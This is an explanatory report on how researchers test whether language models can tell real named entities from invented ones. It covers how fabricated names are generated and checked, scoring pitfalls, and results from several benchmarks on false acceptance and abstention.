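# Existence questions as a test of what language models know about their own memory

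## What does a question about existence ask of a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on a very large body of writing sets its internal numbers, called weights, and the model can then retrieve much of what that writing contained about people, places, books and diseases. A model's parametric memory is what it can produce from its weights alone, without a search engine or a document to read from. Existence questions are one way to test that memory. They ask whether a named thing is real, without assuming anything about it.

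Two such questions come from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which pairs each unreal name with a real one of the same type. "Is Arecibo Observatory real or fictional?" is easy to answer because Arecibo was a radio telescope in Puerto Rico. "Is Ptolemenko Observatory real or fictional?" uses a name that researchers invented. A person with a web browser could settle both in a minute, and a model with a search tool often could too. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, Jung and Gonen (2026) noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain when asked about things that do not exist, probably because the search finds nothing.

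Without search, the model has only the name and what its weights retain from training. "Ptolemenko" resembles Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer, with a Slavic ending, and plenty of real places have "Observatory" in their names. The name therefore suggests a real place, and the only evidence against this is that the weights contain nothing else about it. A correct answer of "fictional" might reflect that lack of information, a guess that the name sounds made up, or a habit of answering "fictional" when in doubt. The answer alone does not show which.

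A question that takes a thing's existence for granted adds a further difficulty. Jung and Gonen asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", a name they had made up from pieces of real event names. Gemma placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. To say that there was no such crash, Gemma would have had to reject the question's premise. It could answer "Is the Delta Air train crash a real event?" with either yes or no without doing so.

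### Real, met in training, or remembered

It is easy to confuse whether X is real, whether the model encountered X in training, and whether the model can recall facts about X, that is, produce correct and specific ones. The first depends on the world and the second on the training data, while the third can be determined only from the model's performance. For famous things the answer to all three questions is yes, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse, but for other kinds of entity the answers differ.

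| Kind of entity | Is it real? | Did the model meet it in training? | Can the model recall facts about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (Arecibo Observatory) | Yes | Yes, many times | Yes |
| Obscure (a lower-league athlete) | Yes | Perhaps, a few times | Few or none |
| Fictional (Sherlock Holmes) | No | Yes, many times | Yes, facts about the stories |
| Fabricated (Ptolemenko Observatory) | No | No | No; any detail is an invention |

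A language model can know many facts about Sherlock Holmes even though he never existed. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates fictional names from freshly invented ones because many of the fictional names have probably appeared in training data. To answer correctly whether their bearers exist, a model must have stored that the facts belong to a story. Models can do this. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance.

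The obscure athlete and the invented observatory are the harder pair to tell apart. The athlete is real and the observatory is not, but the model may have no memory of either. If so, even perfect access to its memory would not distinguish them, and it could accurately report only that it has no record of either.

A failure to recall something also doesn't show that it was absent from the model's training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. It first gave a model the original passage up to the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply the answer. It then asked about the same fact out of context, in two phrasings and in both directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of late 2025, had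 stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning before the answer they failed to recall 26–34%. The bar for recall was high, since a model had to answer all four questions correctly, but rarity still made a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

The wording of a test can also blur the three questions. Jung and Gonen's existence prompts include both "Is '{concept}' a real thing?" and "Have you heard of '{concept}'?". For an invented name, the answer to both is no, so mixing them does no harm. For Sherlock Holmes, the answers are no and yes, and for a real village that never appeared in the training data, they are yes and no.

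The word "recognition" is similarly ambiguous. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) counts a model as recognising a public figure if it indicates that it knows of them, and measures the accuracy of its facts separately. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) counts recognition only when the model supplies a correct, specific fact that nobody could guess from the question. This second standard tests recall. Recognition in the ordinary sense requires only that the model treat the name as familiar, whether or not it supplies any facts.

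The meaning of "know" is even less clear. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five philosophical definitions of the word and reports a survey of about a hundred philosophers and computer scientists, who preferred different ones. Researchers often credit a model with knowing a fact once it completes a single sentence correctly. But a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg, and it is unclear what that model knows.

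### Where the facts are

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds something to those numbers. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, likens the residual stream to a set of sliders. Each slider represents a property, and its position shows how strongly that property is present. Strictly, a slider is a direction in the space of possible lists and need not be a single number. The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text, so they change with every text. Its weights, which determine what each layer adds, stay fixed once training ends.

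Beckmann's example is the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token at a time, combines the two into a slider for this particular man. Further weights connect that slider to others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", so that raising it raises them too. Another attention head carries the result to the last token, and "basketball" becomes a likely next word. This picture is idealised, and the location varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traces factual associations mainly to early MLP layers in GPT-type models and more to the attention components in the Qwen family. In either case, the weights store the link from Jordan to basketball even when nobody has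 mentioned Jordan.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) traces a model's slider for a particular man or bridge to the training task. Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in hundreds of ways, and a model predicts the text that follows better if it treats them all as references to one thing. There was no such pressure to form a slider for the Ptolemenko Observatory. On this account, the fragments of its name should still move the sliders for astronomy and for buildings, but there is no slider for the place itself, so later weights have nothing to retrieve. Beckmann also points out that the associations a model learns in training can be wrong.

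Little of this may be visible in a model's output, as a small example from *Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows. The small model Phi-2 completed prompts ending in "rises to". It gave the real height of 3,724 metres for Mount Cook, in New Zealand, and about 2,800 metres for the invented Mount Silverhorn. The entropy of its next-token prediction, which is higher when probability is more spread out, was 2.14 for the real mountain and 2.36 for the invented one, too close to tell them apart. The activations differed more. When translated into words, those for Mount Cook yielded "volcano", "climbers" and "Peaks", while those for Silverhorn yielded only typical numbers such as 1100 and 1200.

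A more common tool for reading activations is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at some layer and converts it into a score. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, such as activations from true and false sentences, then test the probe on new ones. Nutter and colleagues trained probes on unrelated factual statements and applied them to statements that a given thing exists. On the unmodified Qwen3-14B, real things scored 76% on average and made-up ones 45%. Such a probe can show that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it when it answers.

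### Scoring the answers

The simplest score for an existence question uses the model's own word probabilities. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* ends the prompt with "It is" and looks at the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

If "real" has probability 0.6 and "fictional" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, then p is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75.

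The AUROC is the usual measure of how well such scores, or those of a probe, separate real names from fabricated ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real name scores above a randomly chosen fabricated one. If three real names score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fabricated names score 0.6 and 0.1, there are six pairs to compare. The real name scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

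The right baseline for an AUROC is sometimes higher than 0.5. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested a family of Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names, with 42 of each in each of four categories. Linear probes separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. For athletes, though, counting the tokens in the name was enough to reach 0.61 or 0.68, depending on how the model splits words, even though a token count contains no information about sport.

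AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten leaves it at 0.83, although the model now gives even its highest-scoring name only a 9% chance of being real. The new scores are poorly calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model scores ten names at 0.8, about eight of them should be real. Calibration depends on the mix of names as well as on the model. People mostly ask about things that exist, so confidence that suits ordinary use will look too high in a test where half the names are invented.

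A model can answer an existence question wrongly in two ways. A false acceptance treats a fabricated entity as real, and a false denial treats a real entity as non-existent. On a test with 100 real and 100 fabricated names, a model that always answers "no" makes no false acceptances but 100 false denials. If the test had only fabricated names, that model would get a perfect score. A model that accepts 10 of the fabricated names and denies 5 of the real ones is far more useful, but it looks worse if only false acceptances are reported. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* guards against this by subtracting the average p for unreal things from the average for real ones. This cancels any general leaning towards "real", so a model that always answers "no" would score zero.

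Among the models that Jung and Gonen tested, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B were the best at declining to answer questions about invented things, but they also tended to decline more often when asked about common, real ones. Part of their success may come from a general tendency not to answer.

Abstention covers several responses that should be scored differently. A model can express doubt, admit ignorance or reject the premise of the question. If asked about a real lower-league athlete, a model can fairly answer "I have no information about this person", but "this person does not exist" is a false denial. Both answers are acceptable if the athlete is invented. A test that scores all abstentions the same way will therefore miss the difference between admitting ignorance and falsely denying that a real person exists.

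### The nonsense questions put to GPT-3

The argument over whether models can notice that a question has no answer began in earnest with GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside testers in 2020. That July, Kevin Lacker asked it "How do you sporgle a morgle?" in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), and it answered that you use a sporgle. Lacker's prompt contained only sensible questions with factual answers. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded by changing the prompt to describe an AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) tested a version of this prompt. GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions but accepted only 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the sensible questions it rejected were unanswerable, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar. At first GPT-3 also rejected "How does a computer hard drive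 work?", apparently because every example in the prompt that began with "how" was nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the examples fixed this.

A similar exchange took place in 2022, before a larger audience. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), an essay the cognitive scientist wrote for *The Economist*, described questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. These were presupposing questions, mostly about real things in impossible situations. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. A LessWrong user called rictic replied in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), using a prompt that again invited the answer "yo be real". Rictic tossed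 a coin to decide whether each question would be sensible or nonsense, and reported that GPT-3 now told them apart reliably.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating the ordinary from the unusual rather than sense from nonsense. He added "I don't know" as a third permitted answer and tried odd but meaningful questions. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was unreliable.

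A commenter under rictic's post raised a different objection, about base rates. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, perhaps one in 10,000. At that rate, a model needs evidence favouring nonsense by about 40,000 to 1 to become 80% confident that a question is nonsense. Once the model has been told that some questions are nonsense, the rate it should assume may be more like one in three, and evidence of 8 to 1 is enough. A superficial cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, could supply that much. The numbers are guesses, but the same reasoning applies to existence questions, because the words "real or fictional" also tell the model that the subject may be made up. A model that passes has shown that it can tell real from fictional when asked to, which is a lesser ability than objecting unprompted to a question about a crash that never happened.

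Another comment on the same post noted that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later in 2022, handled the nonsense questions without any special prompt. Hofstadter's own view of such systems had changed by the summer of 2023, according to a podcast interview documented in *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning and AI* (2023). In *When the Text Is Silent*, two models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of plausible invented names.

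## How are the invented names made, and what can spoil the test?

A fabricated name must resemble real names, or a model could reject it by its sound alone. It must also refer to nothing, or "yes" would be the right answer. These requirements conflict, because the more closely a name resembles real ones, the more likely it is that something already has that name. Researchers make such names by recombining pieces of real ones, by generating new words from letter statistics, or by writing them, sometimes with a language model's help.

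### Recombining real names

Jung and Gonen built *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombination, with one method for technical terms and another for the names of particular things.

Their program starts from a real term, such as "nuclear chemistry", and replaces half of its words, here "nuclear". To make a replacement, it cuts other real words in two, keeping common prefixes and suffixes whole, and joins the first part of one word to the last part of another. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", so the new term is "entermolecule chemistry". The replacements can also be ordinary words, so some terms contain no new word. "Hemophilia lymphoma", for example, joins the names of two real diseases.

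Names of particular things often combine a common frame, such as "International Music Competition", with a distinctive part, such as "Geneva". The program counts words and phrases within a category, such as conferences. It treats two- and three-word sequences that recur often as frames, and somewhat rarer words or phrases as distinctive parts. For example, it joins the frame "Methods in", which occurs in names like "Computational Methods in Systems Biology", to the distinctive part "Intelligent Human" to make "Methods in Intelligent Human". The same procedure produced "Battle for Wagner" and, less convincingly, "triathlon at the Shooting Championships".

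The method is easy to repeat, and the collection contains about 37,000 terms and 25,500 entities. Jung and Gonen left out people to protect privacy. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of 50 terms and 60 entities from 1 to 5, with rare real names for comparison. The last column gives kappa, which measures how much the two raters agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

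| What the raters judged | Invented names | Rare real names | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of terms | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.06 |
| Specificity of terms | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.40 |
| Plausibility of entities | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.32 |
| Specificity of entities | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.55 |

Only the difference in the specificity of entities was statistically significant. This result doesn't show that the invented names are as plausible as real ones, because the sample was small and the raters hardly agreed on which terms were plausible. The difference in specificity matters for scoring because a name like "Methods in Intelligent Human" could be a conference, a book or a clumsy description, and a model that explains what the words probably mean has not clearly claimed that such a thing exists.

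### Generating names from letter statistics

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, generated entirely new words with a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. The program cuts every word in a list into overlapping groups of letters. In pairs, "ability" becomes ab, bi, il, li, it and ty, with extra markers for the start and end of the word. The program then counts how often each group follows each other group and turns the counts into probabilities:

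P(next group is j, given current group i) = count(i → j) / total count of groups that follow i

If "il" follows "bi" three times in the list and "ir" follows it once, the chain moves from "bi" to "il" with probability 3/4. The program starts at the beginning-of-word marker and draws one group of letters after another until it reaches an end marker. The resulting word has the letter patterns of the list but usually no meaning. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used pairs of letters for countries and groups of three for cities, drugs, diseases and ordinary nouns. In one of their finished statements, the city of "Staakess" is in the country of "Soldovadago".

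Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) reused these names in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They preferred them to obscure real names because nobody can establish whether a given obscure entity appeared in a model's training data.

### Writing the names

For *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) wrote names by hand and sorted their questions by difficulty. Thirty questions use obviously invented names, as in "What is the capital of Karvistan?", and another thirty use more plausible ones, as in "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, refused to answer 40% of the first set and 13% of the second. This suggests that a model can reject a name partly by its sound. Sound may not explain the whole difference, though, because "Valmora" sounds about as invented as "Karvistan" to an English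 speaker, and the two sets also ask about different kinds of fact.

Other researchers ask a language model to write the names. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) began with facts from Wikipedia, such as that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria, Australia. They then had Gemma 4 31B, a larger Google model, supply substitutes with a similar background, so Peiper's replacements have Australian-sounding names. The rest of the sentence can stay the same, so real and invented people can be compared closely. But a longer prompt about an invented cyclist still describes Peiper's career, and Srinivas and colleagues warn that these details could distract the model.

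The instructions in *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that replaces real names in documents with invented ones, tell the writing model to avoid ordinary first names and surnames, small edits of famous names, jokes and nonsense strings. The names must be plausible and pronounceable for an English speaker, but still look clearly invented. That last rule suits a benchmark about reasoning from documents, which aims to keep the tested model from relying on its memory. In an existence test, it would let the model recognise an invented name from its appearance alone.

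### Checking that the name is unused

The two things to check are whether anything has the invented name and whether the name appeared in the model's training text. Databases and web searches help mainly with the first, and searches of the training text help mainly with the second.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad looked up their invented cities and countries in GeoNames, a geographical database. They then searched Google for the word "city" or "country" followed by the name, and dropped any name within one or two letters of a real one. They first checked invented drugs with SciSpaCy, a program that labels biomedical words, and invented diseases against their own list of real ones.

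| Kind of name | Generated | Left after the first check | Left after the Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |

More than half of the invented city names failed, so imitating the spelling of real names often produces an existing name or a close match. The searches were also narrow. For drugs, the search was "medicine" plus the name, which might not turn up a company or village with the same name.

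Jung and Gonen searched for each invented name in Dolma v1.7, an open corpus (a large collection of text) with more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias. They used infini-gram, a tool that counts how often an exact phrase occurs in the corpus. Because the tool is case-sensitive, they searched for each name as generated, in capitals, in title case and in lower case. They used a name such as "entermolecule chemistry" in a question like "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" only if all four searches found no matches.

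Searching a corpus for an exact name misses descriptions that use other words. For example, one of the invented events is the "Dock Hill miners' strike". A corpus could describe miners at a place called Dock Hill stopping work without using that exact phrase, and the search would return zero results.

Zero matches in Dolma don't prove that a thing doesn't exist, because many real things never appear in any given corpus and Dolma has a cutoff in 2023. They also don't prove that a particular model was never trained on text containing the name, since most models learned from other text, much of it unpublished. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their synthetic names are absent from training data they cannot fully inspect. They treat the names as deliberately unfamiliar, which is a weaker and safer claim than saying the models have never seen them.

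A corpus search gives much better evidence of a model's exposure to a name when the model was trained on that corpus. The open model OLMo-7B was trained on Dolma v1.7, and the open Pythia models were trained only on The Pile, another open corpus. For these models, zero matches show that the exact name was missing from the main training text, though the thing may still exist. If developers later tune a model to follow instructions, the tuning adds text that the search does not cover.

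Srinivas and colleagues chose Pythia for this reason. Their dataset covers eight kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which company owns a product. For each kind, they sampled 1,000 names, half real and half invented, and counted how often each occurred in The Pile. In the training portion, the median count across the eight kinds ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones. In the smaller validation portion, the medians were 0 to 2 for real names and 0 for invented ones.

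The gap is large, but a median of 2 means that at least half of the invented names in that group occurred in the training text. Invented names of people matched existing names most often, presumably because a plausible first name and surname usually belong to somebody. Srinivas and colleagues also generated several substitutes for each real name, too many to check individually. In their dataset, "invented" is a good but imperfect proxy for "unseen".

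Brzezinka faced the same problem with 168 invented Polish names, such as "Roman Lewandowicz". Brzezinka screened them for form and possible confusion with real names, and checked the writers, musicians and cities with a search engine, but acknowledges that a few may still belong to obscure people or places. The argument for keeping them is that the models would almost certainly not know those people or places either. This is a good defence if the test is about memory, but not if it is about existence, because a model that denied the existence of a real Roman Lewandowicz would be wrong and still be marked right.

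### Differences that have nothing to do with memory

An invented name that refers to nothing can still differ from real names in ways that a model, or a probe reading its activations, could exploit. Length is the easiest difference to measure. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, tends to give common strings their own token, so famous names often need fewer tokens. With the tokenizer of the two smaller Bielik models, Brzezinka's famous athletes averaged 3.19 tokens and the invented ones 3.90. Because of that gap, token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.68. For writers and musicians the AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51, so it is possible to match lengths closely. For cities it was 0.64 with the smaller models' tokenizer, because several large cities take a single token and no invented place name can match that.

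The fragments, or tokens, that make up an odd-sounding name can also reveal that it is invented. Each token enters a model as a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, before any layer has processed it. Galeone and colleagues found that the overall magnitude of these numbers was enough to separate invented from real entities with 83% accuracy. At that stage the model has not combined the tokens into a name or retrieved any facts. A detector of unfamiliar names therefore has to score considerably above 83% on this set before its accuracy is much evidence about memory.

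Checks meant to protect a test can introduce new differences between real and invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept a real drug name only if SciSpaCy labelled it a chemical, and an invented one only if SciSpaCy did not. SciSpaCy's label would therefore separate the two groups perfectly, and a probe trained on the same names might pick up the spelling features that SciSpaCy responds to. The statements about cities have a simpler problem, because each invented city comes with an invented country and the statement therefore contains two strange names, where a statement about a real city contains none.

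Choosing names by how a model responds to them can also bias the test. Nutter and colleagues dropped five candidate entities that the unmodified model had misjudged, four of them made-up. They wanted to measure how further training damages a model's ability to tell real entities from made-up ones, and removing these errors from the baseline helps with that. But it also makes the unmodified model look better at the task than it was.

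Some names contain enough information for a lucky guess. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* uses invented entities to measure this. Invented people and projects score at most 0.02 on its scale of recognition, but invented research papers score 0.06. A model can infer roughly what a paper is about, and where such work usually appears, from a title beginning "Curriculum Distillation Under Label Scarcity". The study subtracts that 0.06 when it compares groups of papers.

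Finally, an invented name can become real if somebody coins the term or founds the conference after the corpus was collected. Publishing a benchmark also puts its names on the web, where later models may learn them as names from a benchmark. Jung and Gonen's answer is to generate a new set with the same program whenever one is needed.

### Controls

A third group, of obscure real entities, helps to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of the invented names' oddness. Brzezinka used lower-league athletes, small villages, and minor writers and musicians. Comparing them with famous entities involves only real names, so the way researchers invent names cannot explain a difference. Comparing them with invented entities tests for oddness, since the model should know neither group and a pure measure of familiarity would give an AUROC near 0.5. For athletes, a measure of how widely activity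 spreads across a layer's units gave 0.70 to 0.82. Brzezinka treats this as an upper limit on the effect of the invented names' odd look, because the models may have been slightly familiar with the obscure athletes.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as obscure. Brzezinka relied on judgement, while Jung and Gonen counted how often each name occurs in Dolma. They called a name rare if it occurred 15 times or fewer and common if it occurred 500 times or more. Counting is easier to reproduce, but it measures a model's own exposure to a name only if the model was trained on Dolma.

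A second control is to match the groups for length, which must be counted in each model's own tokens. For the same set of cities, token count gave an AUROC of 0.64 with one Bielik tokenizer and 0.49 with the other. Obscure names need matching too, because with the smaller models' tokenizer, token count separated famous from obscure athletes at 0.69, slightly better than it separated famous from invented ones.

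Real names that sound invented can help show whether a model is judging names by their sound. Galeone and colleagues included ten, among them Vanuatu, a country in the Pacific. Gemma 2 2B answered 60% of these questions correctly, and all 45 of the other questions about real things, 20 of which were obscure. Its errors were apparently wrong answers rather than refusals, since the researchers report no false refusals before they intervened on the model. Ten questions are too few to settle much, but a larger set would be a useful check on any model that rejects invented names well.

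Researchers can also use things that came into existence after a model's training ended as a comparison. A new species or company is real and was named in the ordinary way, but the model should have no memory of it. As with an obscure athlete, the model can reasonably answer that it doesn't know of the thing, but not that the thing doesn't exist. Researchers have to choose these things carefully, because people often write about a bridge or an election years in advance. The set also has to be replaced for newer models, whose training data will cover everything in it.

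Fictional entities should be grouped separately from invented names, because a model can reject them by remembering the story they come from. Nutter and colleagues used 49 fictional entities and 47 invented names. Both groups included people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. On a sample of 40 names from each group, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave fictional entities an average 8% chance of being real and invented names 21%. Qwen3-14B gave both groups about 6%. Pooling the groups would have hidden that Llama rated them differently and Qwen did not.

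Nutter and colleagues also checked their scores, which likewise come from the probabilities of word pairs such as "real" and "fictional". In four of the seven phrasings they tried on Qwen3-14B, the two words together typically had less than 5% of the total probability, so the score ignored most of what the model might have written. When they sampled longer replies and had another model judge them, the unmodified models separated real from unreal names even more clearly. The judge needed careful instructions because a reply that something is "not a real person, but rather a virtual assistant" implies that it exists but isn't a person.

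## How often do models accept things that do not exist?

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the invented names in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They tested six small open models on the whole collection and the others on parts of it. They asked four questions about each name: whether the thing exists, what it is or means, when it happened or first appeared, and where. The last three questions presuppose that the thing exists.

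Asking six models four questions about each of more than 60,000 names produced about 1.5 million answers, too many for people to read, so another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted them. It had to count requests for context and answers to a corrected question as abstentions, along with the usual forms. An answer was a false acceptance if it gave information about a nonexistent thing as though it existed, without enough caution.

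Four graduate students labelled 120 of the answers to check this judge. The check leaves out one student at a time, then compares that student's labels and the judge's with those of the other three. The judge did at least as well as each student. The method gives the judge some leeway because a model costs less than a person, but its estimated chance of matching or beating a student was 98%. A remaining weakness is that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the tested models, so it marked its own answers.

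### Asking whether and asking what

On average, the six models wrongly accepted 16.2% of the invented things when asked whether they exist, and 33.4% when asked what they mean. Questions about dates and places fell in between, at 22.0% and 28.7%. Gemma 3 12B raises all four averages. Without it, the averages are 10.2% for existence and 22.8% for meaning, so the rate still roughly doubles. All six models did worse on meaning than on existence.

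Jung and Gonen tested a wider range of models on a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. The table gives the percentage of false acceptances for four of them. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was run at its lowest reasoning effort.

| Model | Invented names | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Terms | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
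| | Entities | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Terms | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| | Entities | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Terms | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| | Entities | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Terms | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| | Entities | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, accepted only 2.8% of invented terms when asked whether they exist. But it accepted 29.3% of invented entities, which is no better than its result when asked what the entities are. The names may be part of the reason. One invented entity is the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and a city the size of Melbourne could easily have a small festival of that name, whereas a real scientific term would normally appear in many papers. If so, Gemini's "yes" answers depended on how likely the entities were to exist, and little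 on memory.

### Why a presupposing question draws out an invention

GPT-OSS 20B shows the effect of the question most clearly. It accepted 4.7% of the invented entities when asked whether they exist, but supplied a location for 80.4% of them. Since both questions covered every entity, the model must have given a location for at least three-quarters of the entities in one conversation but not confirmed that they exist in another.

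The difference probably arises because the two questions make different next words likely. An answer to "Is X a real event?" will probably begin with some form of yes or no, and a lack of associations with X directly affects which. An answer to "Where did X take place?" will probably begin with a place. People rarely ask where something happened unless it did happen, so the training data contains very few such questions that are answered with a denial. For the model to deny the event, the unfamiliarity of the name has to outweigh that expectation, even though parts of the name suggest places that would fit. Once the answer has begun with a town, the next words will tend to add details about it.

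This suggests that models do not routinely check their memory before they answer. People who try to recall where a train crash happened usually notice when nothing comes to mind, and this stops them from answering. In GPT-OSS 20B, whatever supports the answer "no" seems to affect the model's answers mainly when the question is about existence.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS 20B simply tends to answer "no" to such questions, because the word "exist", like the words "real or fictional", suggests that the thing may be unreal. Jung and Gonen cannot rule this out, because they compared invented names with real ones only for other models.

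Presupposition also cannot be the only explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B gave a date for only 0.9% of the invented terms but accepted 14.3% of them as real when asked directly. Jung and Gonen suggest that the range of possible answers matters too, since a date has to be retrieved but a meaning can be put together from the words in the name. They also asked about a term's etymology, its uses and its relation to other terms, and models falsely accepted more terms when asked these questions than when asked about dates and places. One such question, "What are the primary advantages of X?", is easy to answer about almost anything.

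Their results for separate groups of names fit this idea. When asked about meaning, the six models accepted an average of 47% of invented diseases made from real words, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and 22% of a smaller set of medical names that includes coined words such as "Airsicol" and "Convulorrhea". All six models showed this gap. The gap also appeared on existence questions, at 22% against 10%, so real words seem to make a name more believable as well as easier to explain.

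Some false acceptances are therefore worse than others. Defining "hemophilia lymphoma" as a lymphoma in someone with haemophilia is a reasonable reading of the words, even if it wrongly implies that doctors use the term, whereas any year given for its first description would be invented. The single rate for meaning counts these failures equally, and the rates for dates and places are better evidence of fabrication.

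### Invented species, shops and microbes

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, had already asked 13 models about invented things, but every request assumed that the thing existed, as in "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" One set contained 8,000 names made by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The other contained 1,950 businesses, events and brands that language models had made up. Models often recognised their own inventions as unreal, so two models proposed each batch of names and a third combined them.

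The 13 models accepted an average of 58% of the mixed names and 24% of the made-up businesses, events and brands. Every model did worse on the mixed names. The figures are clear on this, although the discussion in *HalluLens* describes the difference the other way round. A Latin species name gives a model much more to base an answer on than the name of a shop does. One of the Claude models called the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" a flowering plant native to Mexico. That answer may come from the second word, which is used in the names of real species to honour Townshend Brandegee, a botanist who collected plants in Mexico. The model added that it could say little more with confidence, but it still accepted that the plant existed.

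The rates in *HalluLens* are much higher than those in *PHANTOMBENCH*, even for the same models. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 64% of the mixed names and 34% of the others in *HalluLens*, but only 11% of the names in *PHANTOMBENCH* when asked what they meant. Mistral 7B accepted 86% on average in *HalluLens* and 51% of the *PHANTOMBENCH* names when asked what they meant. The two tests use different names, wording and judges, so rates of false acceptance can be safely compared only within one test. The broad order of the models is more stable. Among the four models that both tests cover, Llama 3.1 8B did best and Mistral 7B worst in each test.

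In another test, reported in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked 57 models to rate their own knowledge of 200 invented microbes, rather than describe them. The names came in four sets of fifty: pairs of English words, such as "Blue Apple"; pairs of Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"; a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"; and an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli". The models could rate their knowledge as limited, intermediate or extensive, and two of the three versions of the prompt also allowed "NA", for no information.

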